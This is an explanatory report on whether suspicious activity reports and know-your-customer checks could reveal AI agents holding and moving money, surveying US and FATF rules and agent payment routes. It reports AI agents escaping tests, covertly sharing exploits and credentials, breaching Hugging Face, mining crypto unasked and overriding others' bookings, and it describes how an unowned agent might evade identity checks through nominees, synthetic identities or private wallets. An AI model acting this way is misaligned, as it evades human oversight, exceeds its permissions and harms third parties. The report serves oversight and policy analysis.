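# Suspicious activity reports as a hidden record of AI agents handling money

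## Suspicious activity reports and accounts run by AI agents

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a bank or other financial firm files when it suspects that money passing through it is connected to crime. Many countries call it a suspicious transaction report. It goes to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), a government body that analyses such reports and passes the results to police, prosecutors and tax authorities. In the United States, the FIU is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

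Lawmakers designed suspicious activity reports (SARs) with human criminals in mind, but AI agents now move money too. These programs pursue a goal without step-by-step direction, and they make purchases, trade cryptocurrency and log in to their owners' bank accounts. An agent operating with no human responsible for it would probably need its own money, and some trace of that money might appear in a SAR. The law bars almost everyone from seeing these reports.

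### What a bank reports, and to whom

The American duty to report comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* gives the test for banks. A bank must file a report when transactions total $5,000 or more and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve money laundering or another crime, or are designed to evade the BSA's rules. It must also file when a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, and the bank has examined the facts and found no reasonable explanation. A bank may therefore have to file without knowing which crime, if any, has taken place. Attempted transactions count as well.

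The currency transaction report, which is far more common than the SAR, covers cash transactions above $10,000 and doesn't require any suspicion. Software can't physically handle cash, so the SAR is the form most likely to contain evidence of an AI agent.

Banks, money transmitters, casinos, stockbrokers, insurers and crypto exchanges all have a duty to file SARs, and together they filed 4.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year. They generally also have to check each customer's identity before taking them on, and repeat the check while serving them. These are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Without them, a SAR would describe a flow of money without linking it to anyone.

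The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, keeps unusually good figures on how its investigators use these filings, and FinCEN reproduces them. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations it opened started from a BSA filing, and in nine-tenths of those the filing was a SAR, so roughly one investigation in ten began with a SAR. Yet 88.6% of the investigations it opened had at least one BSA filing linked to the main subject. Investigators seem to look up a name they already have far more often than they start from a filing.

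### From the Bank Secrecy Act to a global standard

According to FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, the Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report large cash transactions, identify the people making them and keep a paper trail. People can avoid a fixed reporting threshold by keeping their transactions just below it. A later law, passed in 1986, banned "structuring", the practice of arranging transactions to avoid the cash report, and made money laundering a federal crime.

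In 1992, Congress required SARs and abolished the Criminal Referral Forms that banks had used before. According to FinCEN's timeline, the reason was that law enforcement wanted more information on suspicious transactions to support financial investigations. The requirement was later extended to money services businesses under a rule of 2000, to securities brokers and casinos in 2002, futures merchants in 2003, certain insurers in 2005, mutual funds in 2006 and non-bank mortgage lenders in 2012. Regulators typically acted some years after criminals had started using a channel, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to act sooner with AI agents.

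Identity checks tightened over the same period. From 2003, most financial institutions had to run customer identification programs. A 2016 rule, with compliance due by May 2018, required banks and some other firms to identify the beneficial owner of a corporate customer, meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls it, on the assumption that there is one.

Other countries have comparable systems because they follow a common standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing and assesses how well countries carry them out. The current set, FATF (2012), has gone through many amendments, the latest in June 2026. Three of its recommendations matter most for SARs:

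- Recommendation 20 tells countries to make financial institutions report promptly to the FIU when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime or relate to terrorist financing.
- Recommendation 21 protects people who report in good faith from being sued or prosecuted for it, and forbids them to reveal that they have reported, which lawyers call tipping off.
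- Recommendation 29 tells each country to set up an FIU as its national centre for receiving and analysing the reports and passing on the results.

Each country writes the FATF standards into law in its own words, so thresholds and deadlines differ. In October 2018 FATF added definitions of "virtual asset" and "virtual asset service provider" to clarify how the standards apply to cryptocurrency. A service provider is still a firm, so a person or program that holds crypto without a company in between deals with no one who has a duty to report.

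Suspicious activity reports stay in national databases. FIUs share information through the Egmont Group, a network with 182 members, usually on request. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN received 1,131 requests and 888 unsolicited disclosures from foreign units. An agent with accounts in five countries could leave part of the record of its activity in each country's database, and someone would need a reason to combine the parts.

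### Why an agent without an owner would need money

Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, describe a traditional agent as any software that carries out tasks on its own towards a goal supplied by a human. Newer agents take instructions in ordinary language. One or more large language models interpret the instructions, plan the steps and use "tools", which are connections to outside resources such as the web, a wallet or a payment service. An agent-run account is an account or wallet whose transactions an AI agent starts, whoever owns it.

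Language models need powerful processors, which the developer or the user ordinarily pays for. An agent that had escaped both would have to get computing power elsewhere, most straightforwardly by renting it. It might also need data, phone numbers, web hosting or subscriptions to other software. It would also have to pay people for any jobs that require a person, such as signing for a delivery or showing a face to a camera during an identity check.

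Safety researchers hold that AI systems with very different final goals tend to develop the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Money is the most flexible resource. Marino and Juels say that acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually indistinguishable from acquiring resources in general, which evaluators already treat as a dangerous capability. They note that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet, presumably because a model that copies itself onto new machines has to pay for them.

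A capable agent could break into servers and run on them without paying anyone, so no bank would see a transaction. This is a serious gap in the argument. The servers' owners may notice and shut them down, which is a reason to rent instead, but nothing forces an agent to rent.

One incident falls between theft and earning. In March 2026, the news site Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* described a paper by a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. According to Axios, the team was building an agent called ROME and found it attempting to mine cryptocurrency during training, without instructions to do so. The agent diverted graphics processors meant for its own training and opened a hidden route from its closed system to the internet. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the episode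 to the older warning about shared intermediate goals. The episode is thin evidence for that theory because it doesn't show what the coins were for, if anything, but it does show an agent trying to turn computing power into money unasked. A firewall at Alibaba's cloud business raised the alarm, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, and no financial institution was involved.

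### The escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, which made all this more than a thought experiment. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, they had been exploiting OpenAI's testing systems for weeks. They found they could leave messages for later agents and built a sort of message board to trade exploits and login credentials. OpenAI staff, unaware of the board, accidentally wiped it while dealing with a server outage. Within two days the agents had found another way to communicate.

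The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Banks have concluded that AI agents handling money concern them. In June, Pape (2026) reported in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two industry leaders had told a banking conference that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. By September, Crosman (2026) was writing about defences against groups of agents in *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms*.

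The press uses "rogue", as in that headline, for almost any agent that goes beyond its instructions. But OpenAI's agents were working for OpenAI, on a task the company had set. Anthropic wrote that in its own incidents the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises it had given them, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. These were alarming failures of control, but everyone could identify the companies involved. An agent with no such company or person behind it is a different problem, and a much stranger one for a bank.

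### Four agents that look alike from the bank

In the simplest case, a delegated agent, meaning one that a customer has allowed to use their account, does what it was told. For example, a customer gives an assistant a bank login and asks it to pay the electricity bill, and it does. This is already common enough that big US banks have noticed such agents in customers' accounts, as CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026. The customer may be breaking the bank's terms of service, but no one has committed a crime.

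A delegated agent can also exceed its instructions. An Australian man asked his assistant to move him up the waiting list for a full gym class. Axios reported that the agent discovered the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. Marino and Juels imagine a financial version, in which an agent given some cryptocurrency and told to increase it launches a pyramid scheme. The customer never asked for a fraud, but the account belongs to the customer, so investigators have someone to question.

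A criminal who runs an agent intends the harm it does. A fraudster might have an agent open dozens of accounts under stolen identities and move a victim's savings through them faster than any human could. That example is hypothetical, but Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, said after the Hugging Face breach that "threat actors will intentionally deploy" groups of agents like the ones his company had just described. In such cases the agent is a tool, and the person using it is the kind of person SARs exist to catch.

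A rogue agent, in the narrow sense, acts outside the control of any responsible person or company. An example would be a copy of a model that runs on rented servers without anyone knowing and pays the rent by freelancing under an invented name. ROME is the closest of the 2026 cases, but it doesn't fit this definition because it ran on its developers' machines and they stopped it.

Some would deny that this last category can exist, on the grounds that humans create agents and give them tasks, "and so people have to take responsibility for that," as an argument quoted in Scientific American puts it. This principle seems right for courts and legislators, but it doesn't help a bank much. Whoever trained the model on those rented servers could perhaps be made to pay for the harm, but they don't know about the transfers and can't stop them.

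The categories also overlap. A criminal may lose control of an agent, which then keeps operating without him. A rogue agent may pay a human to open an account, and the bank will see an ordinary customer with slightly odd habits. All four agents can produce the same rapid transfers at three in the morning. They differ in who is behind the account, and transaction data alone is often not enough to determine that.

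### Two expectations

One view holds that finance is a good place to spot a rogue agent because ordinary money generally has to pass through institutions. Marino and Juels call this a chokepoint, where banks can monitor payments, halt them and freeze accounts. Their main worry is cryptocurrency, which lacks such a point, though they find some control at the exchanges where people convert it into ordinary money. Banks also have a legal duty to report suspicious activity, even if the report might embarrass an AI company. The test for suspicion suits the purpose well, since a payment that makes no sense for the customer is reportable even if nobody at the bank has considered whether an AI was involved.

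The opposite view is that the reports will not reveal AI agents. KYC checks are meant to identify a human or a company with humans behind it, so a rogue agent with a good false identity will look like any other false identity. The bank will correctly report identity fraud without mentioning the software. Investigators mostly search for people they already suspect, and they will have no reason to suspect an invented person. FinCEN's public warnings shape what banks look for, but of the 12 advisories, alerts, notices and trend analyses it lists for fiscal 2025, only one has AI as its theme, and it concerns deepfakes that human fraudsters use to fool banks. That list predates the escapes of 2026. Because the reports are secret, outside researchers who might recognise the pattern cannot see them.

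These views conflict less than they appear to, because a report about a rogue agent could sit in the database for years, accurate in every figure, without being read by anyone who understood what it described. Several steps determine whether a report is filed and understood. The agent must use an account or wallet at a firm that has a duty to report, and the firm must find the activity suspicious. An employee must then write the report, and might not mention software. Secrecy rules limit whom the firm can tell. Someone in government must then run a search that finds the report, ideally alongside others like it. The public, if it learns anything, will most likely learn it from a court case or from a financial trend analysis, in which FinCEN publishes totals and patterns from many filings.

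## How an AI agent can hold money, and which routes reach a reporting institution

An AI agent can't open a bank account in its own name, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. It can use an account that belongs to someone else, pass itself off as a human, or hold cryptocurrency without a bank. Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent in regulated finance must get through account opening, KYC (identity) checks and money-laundering screening before it can deal with anyone. Gong adds that software-controlled addresses on public blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency, can already pay and trade without these steps.

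This section uses "holding" money loosely. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as an autonomous financial agent if it keeps control of assets or payment credentials, plans and carries out transactions by itself, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks. Either a borrowed card number or a crypto wallet can meet the first condition. Which one the agent uses affects whose name would go in a SAR and whether any firm has a duty to file one.

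### The customer's own login

The simplest arrangement is for a customer to give the agent a bank password or a card number. The bank checked the customer's identity when they opened the account, perhaps years ago, and doesn't check again when the agent starts using it. The bank still has its full duty to report, and a report would name the account holder. That is the right name if the customer authorized the agent, but not if somebody stole the password. In both cases, the bank sees a login followed by payments, and often can't tell who or what made them.

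Businesses tend to do this more formally. Arvanaghi (2026), in *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible*, describes the usual method. An employee signs up on the bank's website, creates an access token (a digital key that lets a program in without the password) and passes it to the agent. The agent can then read balances and transactions, but payments still go through the bank's normal approvals. A token leaves better evidence than a shared password because the bank at least knows it has let software in. Arvanaghi, the chief executive of Meow, which sells a rival arrangement, presents the extra human steps as a defect, but they help anyone trying to trace the money later.

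Tools that connect agents to finance are also becoming more powerful. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, classified more than 1,000 public finance tools by how much they let an agent do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that a growing share of the tools published between December 2024 and July 2025 could carry out transactions as well as read data. The institute looked only at public listings and didn't check that the tools worked as described.

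### A business account opened by the agent

In April 2026 Meow, a San Francisco fintech company, started letting AI agents apply for business bank accounts. A person still has to take part at several points in Arvanaghi's tutorial, *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent* (2026), so The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) goes too far in saying that no human has to initiate any action. Meow isn't a bank, but Grasshopper Bank, which provides the accounts, is a national bank with a clear duty to file SARs.

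In the tutorial, sign-up goes like this:

1. The user connects an AI assistant to Meow and types one line asking for a new business checking account.
2. The user gives an email address, and Meow sends it a six-digit code. The user pastes the code into the chat, although in the version that Arvanaghi described in May the agent fetches it from the inbox.
3. The agent asks for the company's legal name, type, tax number, state of incorporation, address and line of business, or reads them from uploaded documents.
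4. The agent asks for the applicant's name and the purpose of the account, plus any further due diligence questions.
5. The user supplies the tax authority's letter confirming the company's number, the articles of incorporation, and a government photo ID for each person who can sign for the company.
6. The agent collects the email address, role and ownership share of each authorised signer and of anyone who owns 25% or more of the company.
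7. The user opens a link, reads the legal agreements and accepts them.
8. The user opens another link and passes an identity check run by Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to other services.
9. The agent submits the application. The account is usually ready within 48 hours.

An agent with access to the user's email and files could do most of this alone. The investment fund Archetype tried it in April. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that the user typed one prompt and did nothing more until the agent reached the verification documents, which a human had to approve.

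The Plaid check is the serious obstacle. In *Founder Identity Verification*, Crawford (2026) explains that the applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, which Plaid compares with the photo on the document. The applicant then enters a home address and a Social Security number or foreign equivalent. The agent learns only whether the applicant passed, and when. Meow says it withholds the personal data from the AI for security, and because the US customer identification rule makes the bank responsible for verifying that data. The bank must establish the customer's name, date of birth, address and ID number, and keep the record for five years after the account closes. Founders without a US tax number can submit a passport and an address, and the bank decides case by case whether that is enough.

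The customer on record is therefore a company with a verified human behind it. This is a better record than a shared password leaves, but it may be little help in identifying who is running the account a year later.

By default, the agent can only prepare payments, and a human approves or rejects each one. Users can opt in to full autonomy, which lets the agent pay by itself within limits they have set on amounts and recipients. Since late May, the agent has also been able to form the company. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) wrote, "Each agent can run its own LLC" (limited liability company). The identity check for the first company carries over to later ones, so they require no new selfie.

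Someone could thus become the named owner of ten companies after a few minutes in front of a phone camera, with no human looking at the companies' accounts. If that person lost interest or died, the agents would come close to being rogue in the narrow sense, though their paperwork would still be genuine. There is no evidence that this has happened. If it did, having the same owner's name on all ten accounts would help an investigator.

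Meow can see more of what agents do than an ordinary bank could. It gives each agent a separate key with its own permissions and logs agents' actions alongside those of humans, so it can probably tell which agent sent a payment. The value of this information for SARs depends on whether it reaches the people at Grasshopper who review suspicious transactions. Agents can also move money out of the banking system through Meow, which lists transfers of USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, among the services they can use.

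### Nominees, stolen identities and invented ones

An agent with no human on its side still has to produce a face and a matching document to open an account. It might pay or trick a person into opening the account as a nominee, a genuine customer who doesn't control the money. It might also use a stolen identity, or a synthetic one that combines real and invented details. Each of these accounts is at a firm with a duty to file SARs, but the name on file belongs to someone who doesn't control the money or doesn't exist.

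In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Arnold (2026) expects false identities to become a much bigger problem. Arnold argues that generative AI can produce convincing driving licences and bank statements in bulk, which could overwhelm detection methods that still rely heavily on manual work. AI could also manage layers of shell companies, some with synthetic people as their owners. The paper covers sanctions evasion by North Korea and Iran, where humans give the orders, and mixes documented practice with forecasts based largely on interviews. Arnold says that, for now, AI mostly makes old methods faster and cheaper.

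A forged licence alone wouldn't pass the check that Meow uses. Besides matching the selfie, Plaid checks the Social Security number against official records and looks for signs of a synthetic identity. Repeated mismatches go to a human reviewer, and the bank limits the number of attempts.

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench benchmark tests abilities that an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing a financial service's KYC checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's December 2025 trends report tracks 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

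That 60% is an average over 11 tasks, not the rate at which models pass identity checks. The tasks were also simplified, and the AI Security Institute warns that success on them doesn't guarantee success outside the test. The institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted. But the figures are well over a year old and models have improved a great deal since, so they are a poor guide to the limits of today's models.

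Archetype's trial is less rigorous but more recent, and it ran on a live service backed by a real bank. The agent stopped only where the process required a human, and an agent with no human to help it could try to hire one. A rogue agent may well find a nominee easier to get than a forgery that would pass Plaid's checks, and the bank may well find the nominee harder to detect.

### Payment processors and marketplaces

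Suppose an agent translates documents under an invented name, and a client pays it $900 by card through a freelance marketplace. The client's bank and the bank that receives the agent's earnings both have a duty to file SARs, but the companies between them may not.

Outside banking, the duty to report suspicious activity that is most relevant here falls on "money services businesses", which include money transmitters. A money transmitter is anyone who accepts money, or a substitute for it, from one person and transmits it to another person or place by any means. Under the rule FinCEN published in the Federal Register (2011), money services businesses must also run an anti-money-laundering programme, and most must register with FinCEN.

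Taken literally, this would cover almost every company that handles payments, so there are exemptions. The one for payment processors is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *31 CFR 1010.100(ff)*. FinCEN's *Application of Money Services Business Regulations to a Company* (2014) breaks it down into four conditions:

- The company helps people buy goods or services, or pay bills for them. Sending money can't itself be the service they are buying.
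- It works through a clearance and settlement system that admits only institutions regulated under the BSA. An example is the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network for ordinary transfers between US banks.
- It works under a formal agreement.
- That agreement is, at a minimum, with the seller or creditor who receives the money.

The company that had asked FinCEN for this ruling processed card and ACH payments, mostly for non-profit and religious organisations. It met three of the conditions, but FinCEN couldn't tell how it paid the money out. The company was exempt if it made all payouts through a system such as ACH, but not if it used monetary instruments such as money orders.

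FinCEN's *Administrative Ruling on Whether a Company that Offers a Payment Mechanism* (2013) concerned a company that held its customers' money in accounts and paid merchants when the customers told it to. FinCEN decided that the company was a money transmitter. It did not qualify for the payment processor exemption because it acted for the buyers, whereas an exempt processor acts for the seller, collecting what a buyer owes and sending it only to that seller.

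A checkout service that collects card payments for an online shop is generally exempt, while a service that holds a balance and sends it wherever the user likes generally has to file SARs. A freelance marketplace could be exempt or not, depending on whom it has agreements with and how it moves the money. It might also try to claim a separate exemption for a business that transmits funds only as an integral part of selling another service of its own. FinCEN rejected a version of that argument in 2013 because moving money was the only service the company sold.

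The processor exemption makes sense from a bank regulator's point of view. If a processor can use only systems closed to unregulated firms, some institution with a SAR duty will always handle the money. But that institution might see very little. The translator's bank sees a payout from a processor every week or so, while the processor or marketplace may know about the individual jobs, the complaints, and the fact that the translator delivers work around the clock. Exempt firms usually check sellers' identities anyway, because their partner banks insist on it. They could still have the best evidence that a seller isn't human but no BSA duty to report it.

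### Wallets with no company in between

A self-custodied crypto wallet has no customer of record, and no one checks the user's identity. Marino and Juels explain that a user needs only a pair of cryptographic keys to get an address, and can have many addresses. Coinbase, the US crypto exchange, offers a toolkit that lets agents create and manage wallets themselves.

An agent may also be able to spend the money without leaving the blockchain. Mao and colleagues describe x402, a payment protocol started by Coinbase. When an agent requests a paid resource, the website's server replies with machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. It doesn't need an existing account with the seller. If enough sellers accepted such payments, an agent that earned crypto could buy data and computing power this way and support itself without dealing with a reporting institution.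 Mao and colleagues say that x402 had early adopters at the start of 2026 but wasn't yet standardised.

The public ledger shows the amount of each of these transactions and the sending and receiving addresses, so an outside researcher can see far more of a wallet's activity than of a bank account's. But the ledger doesn't contain names, and watching it doesn't oblige anyone to file a report.

Crypto reaches a reporting firm when it passes through an exchange, a crypto ATM operator or a custodial wallet (one where a company holds the user's keys). If the agent has an account at the exchange, the identity problems are the same as at a bank. If it has no account but pays someone who does, the exchange's customer is that person, perhaps a freelancer who did honest work for an employer they never met. The exchange knows the freelancer's name and the address that sent the money. It might find the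 address suspicious, but its report would be about the freelancer. Marino and Juels add that some exchanges enforce KYC poorly or operate from countries that don't regulate them.

A proposed US rule would have required banks and exchanges to keep records, verify identities and file reports for certain transactions with "unhosted" wallets, FinCEN's term for self-custodied ones. FinCEN (2026) withdrew the proposal on 5 October, citing the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. It also dropped a proposal aimed at mixing services, which obscure where cryptocurrency came from. An exchange must still report a transfer to a private wallet if it finds the transfer suspicious. But there will be no routine record of transfers that raised no suspicion at the time, even though an investigator might want one after learning that a wallet belonged to an AI agent.

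### Stablecoin issuers

Agent payment systems often use stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. Unlike Bitcoin, a stablecoin is issued by a company, which could in theory report what it sees. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law that takes effect on 18 January 2027, treats approved issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act.

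Rules that regulators have been writing throughout 2026 will determine how much the issuers have to report. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the April proposal distinguishes the primary market, where an issuer deals directly with those who buy or redeem its coins, from the secondary market, where coins pass between other holders. Issuers would have to file SARs about suspicious transactions, but the proposal "would not impose a secondary market SAR reporting obligation". Issuers would have to be able to block and freeze unlawful transactions in both markets.

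The proposed identity checks have a similar limit. In June, FinCEN and the banking agencies proposed that stablecoin issuers check only their direct customers, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*. The agencies considered a "global" duty covering other holders but provisionally rejected it as unfeasible. Their objection is reasonable, since such a duty would require an issuer to identify a stranger each time a coin changed hands. In August, the Treasury proposed extending liability under the GENIUS Act to exchanges, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*.

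The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, finished its main stablecoin rule in October. The rule covers reserves, redemption, custody and risk management. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the agency left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury. The April proposal would take effect 12 months after a final rule is published, and Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act* gives 9 June 2026 as the comment deadline. The new SAR duty is therefore unlikely to apply before summer 2027. Until then, any issuer that already counts as a money transmitter must report under the older rules.

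If an agent's clients pay it in stablecoins and it pays for its servers in the same coins, all of these transfers are in the secondary market. Under the April proposal, the issuer would have no duty to file a SAR about them, and under the June proposal it wouldn't need to know who the agent was. The issuer could still freeze the coins, but someone would first have to tell it which address to freeze. Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, which is too sweeping for stablecoins.

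### Identity checks designed for agents

Several proposals would give software an identity that a financial firm could check. Gong discusses "Know Your Agent", an extension of KYC that links an agent to the person or institution it acts for, records its permissions and keeps evidence of what it did. That person or institution would remain the legal principal. A draft Ethereum standard called ERC-8004 would create public registries where agents can register an identity and build a reputation. Arnold recommends "know-your-API" standards for agents that connect to financial systems, and wants FATF to tell countries to assess how vulnerable they are to autonomous agents.

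Such schemes suit delegated agents, whose owners would gain from having the bank recognise them. A rogue agent has no owner to register it and has good reason to keep passing as human. Registration might still help indirectly, because if most legitimate agents carried a label, an unlabelled account that behaved like software would look stranger than it does today.

Arnold also suggests that cloud providers should check the identity of customers who rent computing power. This would cover even an agent that uses only cryptocurrency, as long as it rents its servers. But a false name or a nominee could defeat this check too, and cloud providers don't file SARs.

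### The routes compared

The stablecoin row assumes that the 2026 proposals become final unchanged.

| Route | Reporting firm present | Named human | What the firm can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's login or access token | Yes, the bank | Yes, the account holder | Logins and payments; with a token, that software has access |
| Business account opened through Meow | Yes, Grasshopper Bank | Yes, a verified owner, who may no longer be paying attention | Company documents, the owner's identity, payments, the same owner's other accounts |
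| Nominee's account | Yes, the bank | Yes, but someone who doesn't control the money | A genuine customer's file and payments |
| Stolen or invented identity | Yes, the bank | A victim, or nobody | A file that looks complete, and payments |
| Payment service that holds a balance for the user | Yes, as a money transmitter | Whoever passed the identity check | The balance, and who sends and receives money |
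| Exempt payment processor | Only the banks on either side | The seller on file, who may be a nominee or an invention | The banks see payments and payouts; the processor sees the sales but has no SAR duty |
| Self-custodied wallet | No | No | No firm involved; the ledger is public |
| Wallet to exchange | Yes, the exchange | The exchange's customer, possibly just someone the agent paid | The customer's identity and the wallet's address |
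| Stablecoins sent between private wallets | An issuer, with no SAR duty for these transfers | No | Addresses and amounts; the issuer can freeze the coins |

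## What makes a bank file a report, and whether an AI agent would trigger one

Most of the ways an AI agent can move money involve at least one firm with a duty to report. That firm files a report only when someone there finds a transaction suspicious, and US regulations define "suspicious" in some detail.

### The legal test

*Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), sets out the $5,000 test for banks outlined earlier. A bank needs only a reason to suspect one of three grounds, which are criminal proceeds (including attempts to hide who owns or controls them), evasion of the BSA, and transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for the customer, if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

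Automation alone is not a ground for filing a report. It matters only if it makes one of the three grounds more likely to apply. Payroll systems and standing orders have moved money automatically for decades, and no one considers them suspicious. The wording about what a customer would normally do refers to the transaction, not to how it was entered. If a retired teacher's new AI assistant pays her usual gas bill, the bank sees a payment it expects from her.

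The ground that mentions who "controls" the money applies only to the proceeds of crime. A rogue agent that earned its money honestly therefore wouldn't meet it just by hiding behind a nominee, though whoever lied to the bank to open the account may have committed an offence.

Money services businesses, which generally include crypto exchanges, follow eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*. This rule has a lower threshold than the one for banks, at $2,000, and also requires a report when someone appears to be using the business to facilitate crime. Unlike the bank rule, it doesn't mention activity unusual for the particular customer, so an exchange has less reason than a bank to report a customer who is merely behaving oddly.

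Banks must also follow their supervisors' rules on suspected crimes. The FFIEC, the council through which the banking agencies coordinate their examinations, sets these out alongside the BSA test in its manual for federal bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. The threshold depends on whether the bank can identify a suspect. For national banks, the eCFR text requires "a substantial basis for identifying a possible suspect", which could be hard to find if the customer turns out not to exist.

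| Filer | Ground | Minimum amount | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Any of the three BSA grounds | $5,000 | 30 days, or up to 60 without a suspect |
| Bank | Suspected crime, suspect identified | $5,000 | 30 days |
| Bank | Suspected crime, no suspect | $25,000 | Up to 60 days |
| Bank | Crime by one of its own insiders | None | 30 days |
| Money services business | Any of its four grounds | $2,000 | 30 days |

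A firm may also voluntarily report transactions that total less than the threshold, such as a $400 payment that an employee finds disturbing. The law protects the firm from being sued for doing so.

### From a transfer to a report

Suppose a freelance designer has used the same bank for two years. On a Monday night, $8,000 arrives in her account from a company that has never paid her before. Within six minutes, all of it leaves in eleven transfers, each to a different new recipient. The FFIEC manual describes what the bank should do in a case like this.

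At a small bank, an employee might spot the transfers in a daily report of large or unusual transactions. Larger banks typically use automated surveillance. Some of these systems apply rules the bank has chosen, such as flagging any account where most of a large deposit leaves within a day. Others adapt over time, comparing an account with its own past and with similar customers. Either type would probably flag the designer's transfers. A bank may also review an account because an employee noticed something, a subpoena arrived or a regulator warned about a new kind of crime.

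When the system produces an alert, an analyst checks the customer's file for her occupation and the activity the bank expected. Many alerts have ordinary explanations, such as a house sale, an inheritance or a gift. The designer may have won a big contract and paid eleven subcontractors. The bank can ask her. In September 2026, US regulators confirmed that banks may ask customers about a transaction's purpose or the source of the money without breaching SAR secrecy, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

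If no explanation satisfies the analyst, the case typically goes to a manager or committee that decides whether to file. The manual calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment". Examiners are supposed to check that the bank's process is sound and leave individual decisions alone, unless a failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

The 30 days run from "initial detection" of facts that may justify a report. Under the manual, detection happens when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when an alert is raised, and the review may take any "reasonable period of time". If it takes three weeks, a report could arrive more than seven weeks after the transfers and still be on time, or more than eleven weeks if there is no suspect. If the bank recognises that something is urgent, such as laundering still in progress, it must phone law enforcement immediately.

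Once the bank has decided that the eleven transfers look like money laundering, it can file a report. It doesn't have to establish whether the designer, a thief or a program sent them, because investigating the crime is law enforcement's job.

### How few alerts become reports

In 2020, FinCEN divided the work behind a SAR into six stages, listed in Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020). A bank runs a monitoring system, reviews alerts, turns some of them into cases, evaluates the cases, keeps records of those it doesn't report, and files reports on the rest. FinCEN estimated the cost of only the last three stages because, as it explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), it lacked detailed enough data on some of the steps. The government therefore knew least about the early stages, where banks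 discard most of the activity they flag.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* has the best available figures, from a survey of 19 large US banks. In 2017, the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. This ratio is only an approximate conversion rate, because several alerts can lead to one report and some reports start with an employee's hunch. The institute represents big banks, which want lighter rules, and the figures are nine years old, but they should still roughly indicate how few alerts lead to reports.

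The same banks employed just over 14,000 people on this and related work, which is about 1,100 alerts a year per person, counting those who never reviewed one. An analyst with that workload has good reason to accept the first plausible explanation, so an agent that triggers an alert can still get past review if its account looks ordinary.

Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. If that rate held for every bank in the survey, about one alert in 600 would have led to a report that law enforcement followed up on. The American Bankers Association, another trade group, says a bank typically hears nothing after filing. A bank that reported a strange automated account might never learn whether it had found something important, so it would have little reason to look for more.

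Ten institutions, six banks and four money services businesses, filed nearly half of the 2.75 million SARs submitted in 2019. More than half of the 12,148 institutions that filed that year submitted fewer than ten reports each. A change to the monitoring systems of the ten largest filers could therefore do more to reveal AI agents than thousands of small banks could. But an agent can choose to use a small bank, where one employee may review the alerts, research the customer and write the reports.

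### Signs that software is using an account

A bank has ways to tell that software is using an account. Its website can record how fast someone types, how the pointer moves and how long each page stays open. The bank can also see whether a login comes from a home internet connection or a data centre, and whether the customer has used the device before. Transfers a fraction of a second apart and activity at every hour of the day are also clues. If the customer has given the agent an access token, the bank already knows that software is using the account.

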